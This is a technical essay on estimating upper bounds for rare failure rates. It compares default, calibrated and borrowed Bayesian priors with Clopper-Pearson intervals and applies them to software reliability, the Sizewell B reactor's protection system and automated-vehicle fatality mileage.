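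With uniform weights, the adjusted level is 87.2% for 10 trials, 93.1% for 100 and 93.7% for 200. If the trend continues, the level would be about 94.8% for 10,000 trials, and the upper limit after no failures would be 3.65/n instead of 3.69/n. The adjustment becomes very small because nearly all the weight falls on rates that would produce many failures, where Clopper-Pearson coverage is already close to 95%.

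Thulin also uses the posterior as the weight, which narrows the interval much more than uniform weights do. For one failure in 100 trials, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.03% to 5.45%. Uniform weights give 0.04% to 5.08%, and weights from the Jeffreys posterior give 0.08% to 4.13%, which is the Clopper-Pearson interval at a level of only about 84%. After no failures in a large sample, weights from the Jeffreys posterior give a level of about 76% and an upper limit of about 2.1/n, below even the Jeffreys limit. A system with a failure rate just above this limit would still have a 12% chance of no failures. The calculation in effect uses the absence of failures twice, in the limits and in the weights.

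A prior used as a belief, by contrast, multiplies the likelihood, so it affects which values of p are plausible after each record. If an analyst puts the entire prior on p = 1 in 10,000, the posterior stays at that single value however many failures occur. A mistaken belief can therefore reduce coverage to zero. The same prior used as a weight only tunes the level for good coverage at that rate, and the limits still rise with the failure count. If the weight is chosen before the data are seen, Thulin's interval never has coverage below 1 − α′.

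A prior can also determine how an interval splits its error between its two sides. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* extends one such method, "Frequentist, Assisted by Bayes", from normal data to proportions. A 95% interval can split its 5% error in any ratio, and the ratio can vary with p without changing the total. The method chooses the ratios that minimize the interval's average length, weighted by the prior. For normal data, a poor prior lengthens the interval but doesn't change its coverage. For proportions, coverage is only approximate because the method modifies the Wald, Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals.

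Rayleigh Lei and Yajuan Si use the same sort of prior to express a belief about p. They assign a standard normal prior to the logit of p, which puts 95% of the prior probability on values of p between 12% and 88%. The resulting 95% credible interval reaches 95% coverage only when p is between about 24% and 75%. Averaged over all values of p, coverage is 81% with 5 trials and 88% with 50. Their frequentist-assisted intervals have better coverage but are wider.

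### Beta priors centred near zero

An analyst who wants the prior to express a belief about the failure rate usually sets the mean of the beta distribution to the expected rate c and controls its spread with the concentration, which is the sum of its parameters. Catherine Xue, Alessandro Zito and Jeffrey Miller show in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* that this method fails when c is near zero, and that it fails in the same way for the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to more than two outcomes.

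In the example, a prior mean of c = 0.001 and a concentration of 10 give Beta(0.01, 9.99). About 96% of this prior's probability lies below the mean and 90% lies below 1 in a million. Its median is about 10⁻³¹, and a few relatively large values keep the mean at 0.001. Reducing the concentration, which ought to make the prior vaguer, moves even more probability towards zero. The expert prior fitted to the contrast-agent data, Beta(0.042, 27.96), has the same shape because its first parameter is also far below 1.

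Xue and colleagues calculated the coverage of 95% highest-density intervals from this prior with 100 trials. When there are no failures, the interval runs from 0 to only about 0.00003. If the true rate is 0.001, 90% of samples contain no failures and their intervals miss the true rate, so coverage is about 10% even though the prior mean is exactly right. Coverage remains low for true rates below about 0.01 even when the prior is moved so that its mean always equals the true rate.

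Their remedy is to choose the beta distribution with the greatest density at c, while holding either the concentration or the variance fixed. With a fixed concentration, the parameters satisfy

ψ(a) − ψ(b) = ln(c/(1 − c))

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For c = 0.001 and a + b = 10, the solution is approximately Beta(0.226, 9.774). Its mean is 2.3%, far above the target, but 38% of its probability lies below 0.001 and only 8% below 1 in a million. Choosing the median instead of the mean to equal c also works reasonably well for beta distributions, though Xue and colleagues found that it puts less probability near the target and is harder to extend to the Dirichlet.

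The new prior raises coverage at p = 0.001 from about 10% to over 99%, and Xue and colleagues report good calibration across a very wide range of rates. The prior is still risky for a safety claim because its first parameter, 0.226, is smaller than that of the Jeffreys or neutral prior, which produces an even lower upper limit when no failures occur. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 1.03%. A system with a slightly higher failure rate has a 36% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so coverage at that rate drops to about 64%.

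### Two priors and no single posterior

A Bayesian can object that the interval of Lyles and colleagues doesn't describe anyone's belief. Its two priors have means κ and 1 − κ, so at κ = 0.25 the lower limit uses a prior with a mean failure rate of 25% and the upper limit uses one with a mean of 75%. At κ = 0, one prior puts all its weight on p = 0 and the other on p = 1. Heisey, Jennelle and colleagues (2014), in *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance*, call the prior at p = 1 "curiously pessimistic". In their setting, testing deer for a fatal brain disease, this prior means believing in advance that every animal is infected.

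The objection matters in practice because analysts often want more than an interval. After n trials without a failure, they may want the probability that p is below 1/n. With κ = 0.25, the posterior used for the lower limit gives 93% and the one used for the upper limit gives 74%. There is also no single distribution to update after the next batch of trials, or to use in predicting the number of failures in that batch.

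Heisey and colleagues needed a single posterior to combine test results with data on which animals were at higher risk. They regarded Clopper-Pearson as the standard to match because a surveillance programme shouldn't declare an area free of disease too readily. They looked for a prior whose upper bound came close to it and chose the uniform prior. They avoided the Clopper-Pearson prior partly because their software, WinBUGS, had trouble with beta distributions whose second parameter was much below 0.01.

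κ is chosen to achieve coverage, so nobody has to believe either prior. Coverage can be calculated at every p and doesn't depend on how the formula is interpreted. Clopper-Pearson has the same two-prior form, and this doesn't weaken its coverage guarantee. Bayesian and frequentist intervals are also less distinct than the objection suggests. Jin, Thulin and Larsson (2017), in *Approximate Bayesianity of Frequentist Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, show that in large samples the frequentist likelihood-ratio interval is close to a credible interval from Kerman's neutral prior. They also find that, at the usual confidence levels, the Jeffreys interval is a compromise between the likelihood-ratio and Wilson intervals.

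The reply is sound for coverage but doesn't supply the missing posterior. For any κ up to 1/2, the interval contains the 95% Jeffreys interval at every failure count, so it always holds at least 95% of the Jeffreys posterior probability. An analyst can therefore use the Jeffreys posterior for the other questions, as long as they state which prior each number depends on. Little (2018), in *Calibrated Bayesian Inference*, supports Bayesian intervals with good frequentist properties on a similar condition, that "we should not bury the prior distribution". An analyst who only needs to know how high p could be doesn't need a second prior, because the uniform prior already gives an upper bound with almost exactly Clopper-Pearson coverage.

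## Letting earlier data set the prior

Default and calibrated priors contain almost no information about the system being studied, so after 10,000 trials without a failure they can't give an upper bound much below 3 in 10,000. Borrowing, which means using data from earlier or related systems to form the prior, can make the bound several times smaller.

Suppose an earlier version of a system failed 3 times in 100,000 trials, and a new version has run 10,000 times without failing. Updating the Jeffreys prior with the earlier record gives Beta(3.5, 99,997.5). With that as the prior for the new version, the 10,000 clean trials give Beta(3.5, 109,997.5) and a one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 0.64 in 10,000. Without the earlier data, the Jeffreys prior gives a bound of 1.92 in 10,000. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the old record, which gives a bound of 0.70 in 10,000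 before the new version is tested at all.

### Four ways to borrow

Full borrowing assumes that both versions have the same failure rate. The four main methods relax that assumption in different ways.

Empirical Bayes uses the records of many related systems. It treats their failure rates as draws from one beta distribution and estimates the parameters from how much the observed rates vary. Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues (2026), in *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, compute them from the mean rate m and the correlation r between two trials on the same system:

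a = m(1 − r)/r and b = (1 − m)(1 − r)/r

The prior carries as much weight as a + b trials, and this sum grows as the systems become more alike. If many past versions had a mean failure rate of 3 in 100,000 and a standard deviation of the same size, the fitted prior would be about Beta(1, 33,332). After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound would be 0.69 in 10,000. This method needs more than one earlier version, because variation between versions can't be estimated from a single rate.

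A hierarchical model also assumes that the rates vary around a common centre, usually on the logit scale:

ln(p/(1 − p)) ~ Normal(μ, τ²) for every version, including the new one

Here μ and τ have priors, and the analyst averages over their plausible values instead of plugging in one estimate. The model pools the data from all versions when τ is zero, because they then share one rate, and borrows little from earlier versions when τ is large. With only one earlier version, the amount of borrowing depends largely on the prior for τ. Software defaults can also be unsuitable for very rare failures. Menssen and colleagues use a default Normal(0, 2²) prior for μ, which places a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 more than five standard deviations from its centre.

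The power prior, which *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) credits to Ibrahim and Chen (2000), counts the earlier data at a weight w between 0 and 1 by raising their likelihood to the power w. For k₀ failures in n₀ earlier trials and a Beta(c, d) starting prior, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the resulting prior as

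Beta(c + wk₀, d + w(n₀ − k₀))

At w = 0.1, the old record counts as 0.3 failures in 10,000 trials. The prior for the new version is then Beta(0.8, 10,000.2), and the bound on its failure rate after 10,000 trials without a failure is 1.30 in 10,000.

A robust mixture prior combines an informative part with a vague one. For the new version it could be

g × Beta(3.5, 99,997.5) + (1 − g) × Beta(1/2, 1/2)

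where g is the prior probability that the old record is relevant. The posterior is a mixture of the two updated beta distributions, and the weight on the informative part becomes

gP₁(k)/(gP₁(k) + (1 − g)P₀(k))

Before the new data arrive, the probability of k failures is P₁(k) under the informative part of the mixture and P₀(k) under the vague part. If the observed count is much more probable under the vague part, the old record has little influence on the posterior.

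### Average coverage and coverage at one rate

Credible intervals, with or without borrowing, have 95% coverage on average when p is drawn from the prior π(p). The proof is short. By construction, the interval C(k) contains p with posterior probability 95% for every failure count k. Averaging over k therefore also gives 95%, and so does averaging over p, because both are the same joint probability:

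∫ coverage(p) π(p) dp = Σ P(k) × P(p is in C(k), given k) = 0.95

Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, sets out this argument and warns that coverage for a particular group "could be terrible".

In the population of versions described by Beta(1, 33,332), only about 1 version in 800 has a failure rate above 2 in 10,000. For a version with exactly that rate, the upper bound reaches the true value only if there are four or more failures in 10,000 trials, which happens 14% of the time. Coverage averaged over all versions is still 95%. A manufacturer checking its whole product line might accept that average, but someone deciding whether to release one version needs to know whether it is among the bad ones. Hoff makes the same point about household radon, where the counties with unusually high levels are the most likely to get poor intervals and are also of most concern.

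*Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018) notes that empirical Bayes intervals are guaranteed the correct average coverage only in large samples and only if the model linking the groups is true. That model is hard to fit when events are rare. In *Interval Estimation for Small Area Proportions with Small True Proportions*, Franco and Lahiri found that the usual estimate of variation between groups often fell outside its possible range when the groups were small and the rates low. They added a small tuning constant to prevent this.

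In simulations with 200 groups of 20 trials and mean rates between 0.2% and 5%, Franco and Lahiri's beta-binomial intervals had coverage of 94.3% to 99.8%. Coverage for intervals from a normal model fell as low as 87.8%. But the best constant depended on the sample size and the unknown rates, and a poor choice left coverage far below 95%. The simulations drew each group's rate from the assumed beta distribution, so they too measured average coverage.

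### If the new version is worse

Now suppose the new version's true failure rate is 2 in 10,000, more than six times the old version's observed rate. The table gives each method's 95% upper bound for different numbers of failures in 10,000 trials. The mixture starts with equal weights on its two parts.

| Failures | No borrowing | Full borrowing | Power prior, w = 0.1 | Mixture | Mixture's posterior weight on the old record |
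|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 0.64 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 3.91 | 0.77 | 2.21 | 0.79 | 98.8% |
| 2 | 5.54 | 0.89 | 3.00 | 1.07 | 95.7% |
| 3 | 7.03 | 1.02 | 3.73 | 4.38 | 81.5% |
| 4 | 8.46 | 1.14 | 4.44 | 7.57 | 42.7% |
| 5 | 9.84 | 1.25 | 5.12 | 9.66 | 10.1% |

(Bounds are in failures per 10,000 trials.)

With full borrowing, the bound doesn't reach 2 in 10,000 until the new version has failed 12 times. The expected number of failures is two, so this happens about once in 700,000 tests, and coverage is almost zero. Even after a smaller change, to a true rate of 1 in 10,000, full borrowing covers the true rate only 8% of the time.

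The small fixed weight does much better. At a true rate of 2 in 10,000, the power prior with w = 0.1 misses only when there are no failures, so its coverage is 86.5%, the same as without borrowing. But its upper limit after a clean record is lower than without borrowing, which reduces coverage at some other rates, to only 73% just above 1.30 in 10,000. The old record counts for no more than the new one, so a few failures are enough to outweigh it even though the weight never changes in response to the data.

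The mixture responds late to new failures. After one or two, more than 95% of the weight remains on the old record. After three, the weight is still 81%, but the vague part now has enough probability at high rates to raise the bound above 4 in 10,000. The mixture covers a true rate of 2 in 10,000 only when there are at least three failures, so its coverage at that rate is 32%.

*Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, a 2026 scoping review, calls a discrepancy between earlier and current data "prior-data conflict" and reports that methods differ substantially in their sensitivity to it. When events are common, a mixture prior can respond to such conflict after only a few observations. In an example from *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023), the informative part of the prior is Beta(11, 32), which has a mean of 26%, and its initial weight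 is 75%. After four of six patients respond, that weight falls to 47.5%.

The slow response for rare failures comes from the vague part. A uniform prior, a common choice for this part, gives every count from 0 to 10,000 the same probability, about 1 in 10,000. The informative part gives four failures a probability of 1 in 870, so even that surprising count favours the old record by more than 11 to 1. Coverage at 2 in 10,000 is then just 14%. Statisticians call this effect Lindley's paradox, and *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) warns against making the vague part too dispersed for this reason. A uniform prior is extremely dispersed for a failure rate near 1 in 10,000, although it looks harmless for a response rate near 30%.

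Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, argue that the vague part of a mixture prior can be very vague if the analyst chooses its variance and the mixture weight together. In their hypothetical trial with normal data, an almost flat vague part left all the posterior weight on the historical data, however much they conflicted with the new data. Very different pairs of weight and variance can produce nearly the same posterior.

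The remedy also works in the two-version example. With a uniform vague part and a prior weight of only 0.2% on the old record, two failures reduce the posterior weight on that record to about 50%. Coverage at a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 rises to 86.5%, and the bound after a clean record is still only 0.74 in 10,000. However, the 0.2% prior weight is misleading, because a clean record raises it to 94%. Coverage is also only about 52% at failure rates just above 0.74 in 10,000.

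### A clean record can hardly reveal a conflict

When the new version's true failure rate is 2 in 10,000, 13.5% of tests will show no failures, and in those tests the intervals from all of these methods miss the true rate. At the old version's observed rate, 74% of tests would show no failures, so a test without failures is weak evidence that the versions are alike. Any method that adjusts borrowing to the apparent agreement will therefore not detect the difference.

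Letting the data choose the power prior's weight, w, doesn't help here. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes adaptive versions that plug in an estimate of w. If the estimate is the value that makes the new data most probable, seeing no failures gives full borrowing (w = 1), while after two failures w would be about 0.04. Coverage at a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 is 59%, because the bound is too low after zero or one failures.

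The normalized power prior gives w a distribution. If that distribution starts out uniform, 10,000 clean trials move the mean of w only from 0.50 to 0.53, so the data provide almost no information about how much to borrow. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that more data wouldn't remove the uncertainty about w, even if the new data exactly mirrored the old. The proof is for normal data and holds approximately for binomial data.

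Refining the weights cannot remove this limit. As with the default priors, any upper bound below 3/n after n trials without a failure has less than 95% coverage at some failure rates, and borrowing is attractive because it gives such a bound. The justification for a bound of 0.64 in 10,000 therefore has to come from outside the 10,000 trials. It could come from how little the software changed between versions, or from how much earlier updates changed the failure rate. Like an expert's informative prior for a new drug, it is a judgement that can barely be checked against the trial data.

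### Simulations with rare events

Most simulation studies of borrowing concern clinical trials with common outcomes. Menssen and colleagues include tumours that occur in only 1% of control animals. They simulated 5 to 100 earlier control groups of 50 animals and a current control group of 10 or 50, so the expected count in the current group is 0.1 or 0.5. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials has the same expected counts over 1,000 or 5,000 trials.

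They measured how often each method wrongly reported a higher tumour rate in at least one treated group, with a target of 5%. At the 1% tumour rate, the methods were very conservative without borrowing. With 50 current controls, every borrowing method exceeded the target, even though the old and new controls came from the same distribution. With 10 controls, the robust mixtures approached 5% as the number of earlier groups grew. Some of the hierarchical models failed to converge on some datasets at the 1% tumour rate, so their results leave out those datasets.

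Menssen and colleagues then raised the current control rate to 25% or 50% above the historical one, and false alarms increased for all the borrowing methods. Adding a vague component to the prior helped, but error control was satisfactory only where earlier groups varied a great deal and the methods borrowed little. The worst error rate for a robust mixture was about 30%, in a setting with a 50% tumour rate.

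One of the 18 real studies they reanalysed shows the same failure with rare tumours. Four of 50 control rats and four of 50 rats in a treated group had a thyroid carcinoma, so the study gave no sign of harm. But the rate in historical controls was 2% to 3%, and pooling them with the study's own controls made the treated group's risk appear 3.25 times as high, with a lower confidence limit of 1.07. The old data pulled the control rate down, just as the old version's record pulls down the bound for a new version that is worse.

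Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects*, tested a wider range of methods in six clinical settings, none of them with very rare events. Differences between the source and target effects could sharply reduce interval coverage. Borrowing generally increased both power and false positives. When the methods had the same false-positive rate, the differences in power were usually small. No method was best on every criterion, but commensurate priors, which link the old and new parameters through an estimated measure of their similarity, best balanced accuracy with robustness to conflict between the two datasets. Methods that pool the data only after a test finds no significant difference often did poorly. Such a test would be especially weak with rare failures, since it would almost never reject pooling after a record with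 no failures.

### Using the prior only to shorten the interval

"Frequentist, assisted by Bayes" intervals use the prior only to decide where the interval should be short. Yu and Hoff (2016) developed them for normal data in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, building on John Pratt's 1963 work.

An ordinary 95% interval comes from a test of each value θ that rejects the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of possible observations. Yu and Hoff instead reject 5% × s(θ) at one end and 5% × (1 − s(θ)) at the other, and choose the function s to make the interval short under the prior. When they base a group's prior on other groups, they leave out that group's own data, because the guarantee requires s to be independent of it.

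In one of Yu and Hoff's examples, the data have variance 1 and the prior has variance 1/4. An observation at the prior mean gives an interval 3.29 wide, compared with 3.92 for the standard interval. The interval is wider than the standard one when the observation is far from the prior mean.

Yu and Hoff also applied the method to radon measurements from 82 Minnesota counties. Their intervals were narrower than the standard ones in 77 counties, and the standard intervals were 30% wider on average. In simulations based on these data, ordinary empirical Bayes intervals had nearly the same average width as Yu and Hoff's, but the empirical Bayes coverage ranged from about 91% to 98% across counties.

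Exact coverage doesn't carry over to failure counts, so Bartels, Mielke and Glimm (2019), in *Confidence intervals with maximal average power*, settle for at least 95%. For each candidate p, they rank the counts by the ratio

P(k at this p)/P(k averaged over the prior)

and accept counts from the highest ratio downwards until their total probability at p reaches 95%. The interval for an observed k contains every p that accepts it. Averaged over the prior, no other method with guaranteed 95% coverage is better at excluding wrong values of p. In their example with 100 trials and a prior concentrated near 50%, the chance of excluding 45% when the true rate was 55% rose from 46% to 62%, compared with using the Jeffreys prior.

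Applied to the two versions, with the old record as the prior, this method gives the following 95% intervals per 10,000 trials.

| Failures of the new version | Using the old record | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.00 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 5 | 0.48 to 10.5 | 1.62 to 11.7 |
| 20 | 1.04 to 29.1 | 12.2 to 30.9 |

A misleading prior distorts the lower limits. After 20 failures, the new version is plainly much worse than the old one, yet the interval still extends down to about 1 in 10,000. This would matter for proving that an update had made the system worse, but it matters less for a safety claim, which depends on the upper limit.

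Using earlier data lowers the upper limit only a little. When the new data contain no failures, the limit falls from 3.69 to 3.00 in 10,000, because the method now allocates the whole 5% error to upper limits that are too low. Even a long earlier record with few failures can't lower it further, because at any failure rate below 3.00 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in the new data is more than 5%. A one-sided 95% bound already allocates all its error this way and is 3.00 in 10,000 without earlier data, so this kind of borrowing doesn't lower it.

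## Long failure-free records and the decision when to stop

Without an informative prior, only more trials can lower the upper bound on a failure rate. By the rule of three, a 95% upper bound of 1 in a million requires about 3.0 million trials without a failure. One failure raises this to 4.7 million trials, and two raise it to 6.3 million. The Jeffreys prior lowers the requirement to 1.9 million trials with no failures and 3.9 million with one, but its coverage is weaker.

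A system is likely to pass such a test only if it is much better than the target. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing 3.0 million trials without a failure. If the rate is 1 in 10 million, the chance is 74%, so the test rejects about a quarter of systems that are ten times better than required. A test of 4.7 million trials that allows one failure also passes 5% of systems at the target rate, but it passes 92% of those that are ten times better.

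### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system that has never failed will go on without failing. They gave the number of failures per hour a gamma prior with shape a and rate b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of t more is

[(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

If b is small compared with t₀, the chance of another t₀ hours without a failure is about 2⁻ᵃ, as it was for trials. This is 1/2 under the uniform prior and 0.71 under the Jeffreys prior. A 95% chance of n more trials without a failure requires a failure-free record of 19n trials under the uniform prior and 9.3n under the Jeffreys prior.

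A common safety requirement for aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. An observer without other knowledge would need to see a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure to have even odds that another billion will pass without one.

A strong prior shortens the test, but the observer then has to believe the conclusion almost fully before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini took a system that had run for 1,000 hours and asked which priors would give it an even chance of lasting another million hours. One such prior has a = 0.11 and b = 837. Under this prior, the system already had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test. With a = 0.5, the prior chance is 49.9%.

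### The 1993 case against relying on tests

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion using classical statistics. They considered a flight system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

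Engineers normally repair the faults they find in testing, and "reliability growth" models extrapolate the resulting improvement. The improvement slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini examined one command and control system in which, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to six experimental programs and extrapolated it to the aircraft requirement. For one program to meet that requirement, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

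How much redundancy can shorten testing depends on whether the redundant versions of a program fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions, each failing once in a million executions, and the system follows the majority. If the system executes once a second, its probability of failure per hour is only about 10⁻⁸ when the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 10⁻² when they don't. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, coincident failures were far more common than independence predicts. Testing can't rule out rare coincident failures. If they occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none.

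Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a month would need 16 days. The obstacle is thus the number of trials, and it is smaller when testers can run trials much faster than they occur in use and can judge each result correctly.

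Littlewood and Strigini accept several other kinds of evidence but think each adds little. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, a uniform prior gives it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next. After ten successes that is 92%, far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the proof may contain errors and the specification may not match the world. Small design changes preserve confidence better than large ones, but a software repair can introduce new faults. They think combining these sources would only slightly raise the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate.

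IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software in its most demanding class. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability through such testing.

A more practical response is to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes this approach at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its software protection system originally had to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system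 stood behind the software. Testers later supported the weaker claim by running the software on representative demands. About 4,600 demands without a failure are enough to support it with 99% confidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Specifying a complete prior takes more knowledge than most experts have. An engineer may be 90% sure that a system meets its design goal but have no view about how the other 10% is distributed. Choosing a beta distribution adds that information arbitrarily, and after a failure-free record the answer depends heavily on it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the partial belief and gives the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with that belief could produce.

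Bishop and colleagues applied this to the probability that the next demand fails. If an expert has confidence 1 − x that p is at most y, the worst prior before testing puts probability 1 − x on p = y and x on p = 1. The probability of failure is then

y(1 − x) + x

An expert's confidence that p, the probability of failure on a demand, is below some bound supports only a weak claim before testing, because the remaining doubt could all lie at p = 1. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure that p is below 1 in 10,000. A few failure-free demands help a lot, because they rule out p = 1 and make rates near it very unlikely. If the expert is 99% sure that p is below 5 in 10,000, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is 105 in 10,000 before testing and 5.7 in 10,000 after 50 failure-free demands. Further testing cannot bring it below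 5 in 10,000, because the expert's 99% could all lie at that value, unless the expert also gives some probability to the software having no faults.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, instead bound the posterior probability that p meets a target T. The assessor states only a prior confidence θ that p is at most ε, where ε is an engineering goal stricter than T. For a failure-free record, two considerations determine the worst prior.

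- The favourable probability θ goes to p = ε, since that is the rate in the favourable range least likely to produce a clean record.
- The remaining 1 − θ goes just above T. Any of it at or below T would count in the system's favour, and any of it far above T would lose weight faster as clean trials accumulate.

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability that p is at most T is therefore at least

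θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − T)ⁿ]

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a system meets a goal of 1 failure in 100,000 trials, and wants to claim 1 in 10,000. Then θ = 0.5, ε = 0.00001 and T = 0.0001. After 10,000 trials without a failure, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.905 and (1 − T)ⁿ is 0.368, so the guaranteed confidence is 0.905/(0.905 + 0.368), or 71%. After 30,000 trials without a failure, it is 0.741/(0.741 + 0.050), or 94%. The uniform prior gives 63% and 95% for the same records.

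Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed for confidence c:

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)]/(T − ε)

For 95% confidence in this example, the assessor needs 32,700 trials, compared with 8,300 if θ = 0.9 and 57,100 if θ = 0.1. The rule of three requires 30,000, so the conservative method needs fewer trials only if θ is above about 0.56. The conservative method needs many more trials when the target is close to the goal. Claiming 2 in 100,000 with θ = 0.5 takes 294,000 trials, compared with 150,000 by the rule of three. The method cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however long the failure-free record.

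A failure moves the favourable probability θ in the worst prior to the lowest possible rate, because a nearly perfect system would almost never have failed. If the assessor allows p to be zero, one failure permanently reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming a positive minimum rate, set by causes such as catastrophic hardware failure. The guaranteed confidence then depends on that minimum, which can be too small to measure.

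The method is also conservative about only one quantity at a time. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for the probability of meeting a target isn't the worst prior for the expected failure rate, and that substituting one for the other gives overly optimistic results.

### Fatality rates for automated vehicles

Automated driving became the standard example of this problem after Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published their mileage estimates for the RAND Corporation in 2016. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By Kalra and Paddock's method, automated vehicles must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance.

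Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same target, with an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. If prior confidence in meeting the goal is 90%, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough, but at 10% the requirement rises to 476 million. They suggest that high confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these more thoroughly than machine-learning software.

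The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence. A vehicle as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a fatality, so a regulator who approved every vehicle with such a record would approve nearly half of those at the human rate. The prior protects against this only if 90% of the vehicles that reach road testing are 100 times safer, or if other evidence justifies that confidence for this vehicle.

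With no fatalities, the mileage needed to match human drivers is 275 million under the uniform prior and 69 million under Zhao and colleagues' theorem, assuming 90% prior confidence and a minimum rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. After one fatality, the theorem requires more miles than the uniform prior, about 1.6 billion compared with 435 million.

Kalra and Paddock also considered a vehicle 20% safer than human drivers. Showing that it was safer would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 fatalities. Zhao and colleagues compare this with 6.4 billion miles for the uniform prior and 79 billion for their own method, but those two figures are for a stricter claim, that the vehicle's fatality rate is at least 20% below the human rate. After 43 fatalities in 5 billion miles, the uniform prior gives an upper bound of 1.12 fatalities per 100 million miles, almost the human rate, so the classical and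 uniform-prior analyses nearly agree when applied to the same claim.

By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million automated miles on public roads. Even if none of those miles had involved a fatality, the 95% upper bound on the fatality rate would have been 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the rate for human drivers. Disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over, are more frequent and so give narrower intervals, but their rate doesn't measure how often the car would crash. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements.

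Conclusions also depend on how much detail the record contains. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's planned manoeuvre. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They show that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively. In their illustrative log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one set of driving conditions, misses two dangers and raises two false alarms. Under the uniform prior, the upper bound on the rate of missed dangers is 1.3 in 10,000. If the log recorded only the total of four failures, the bound on the rate of failures of any type would be 1.8 in 10,000.

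Salako and Muhammad also describe staged deployment, in which a small fleet limits the early risk and grows as its safe record lengthens. For a 95% chance of no failure in the next stage, Littlewood and Strigini's prediction formula with a uniform prior limits that stage to about 5% of the mileage already completed, so the fleet would have to grow slowly.

### Why coverage depends on the stopping rule

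Suppose a system fails for the first time on trial n = 10,000, and testing ends there. The tester may have planned n trials, or may have planned to stop at the first failure. The probability of exactly one failure in n planned trials is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, while the probability that the first failure comes on trial n is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two differ only by the factor n, which cancels in Bayes' theorem because it doesn't depend on p. The posterior is therefore the same under both plans, and the 95% Jeffreys interval is 0.11 to 4.67 per 10,000.

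Confidence intervals do depend on the plan for when to stop, because coverage refers to the other samples the tester could have obtained. For a fixed number of trials, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.025 to 5.57 per 10,000. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* gives the corresponding exact interval for sampling until a fixed number of failures. When the test stops at the first failure, this interval is 0.025 to 3.69 per 10,000. The upper limit is lower because the test was certain to end with a failure, so only the length of the failure-free run before it provides information about p.

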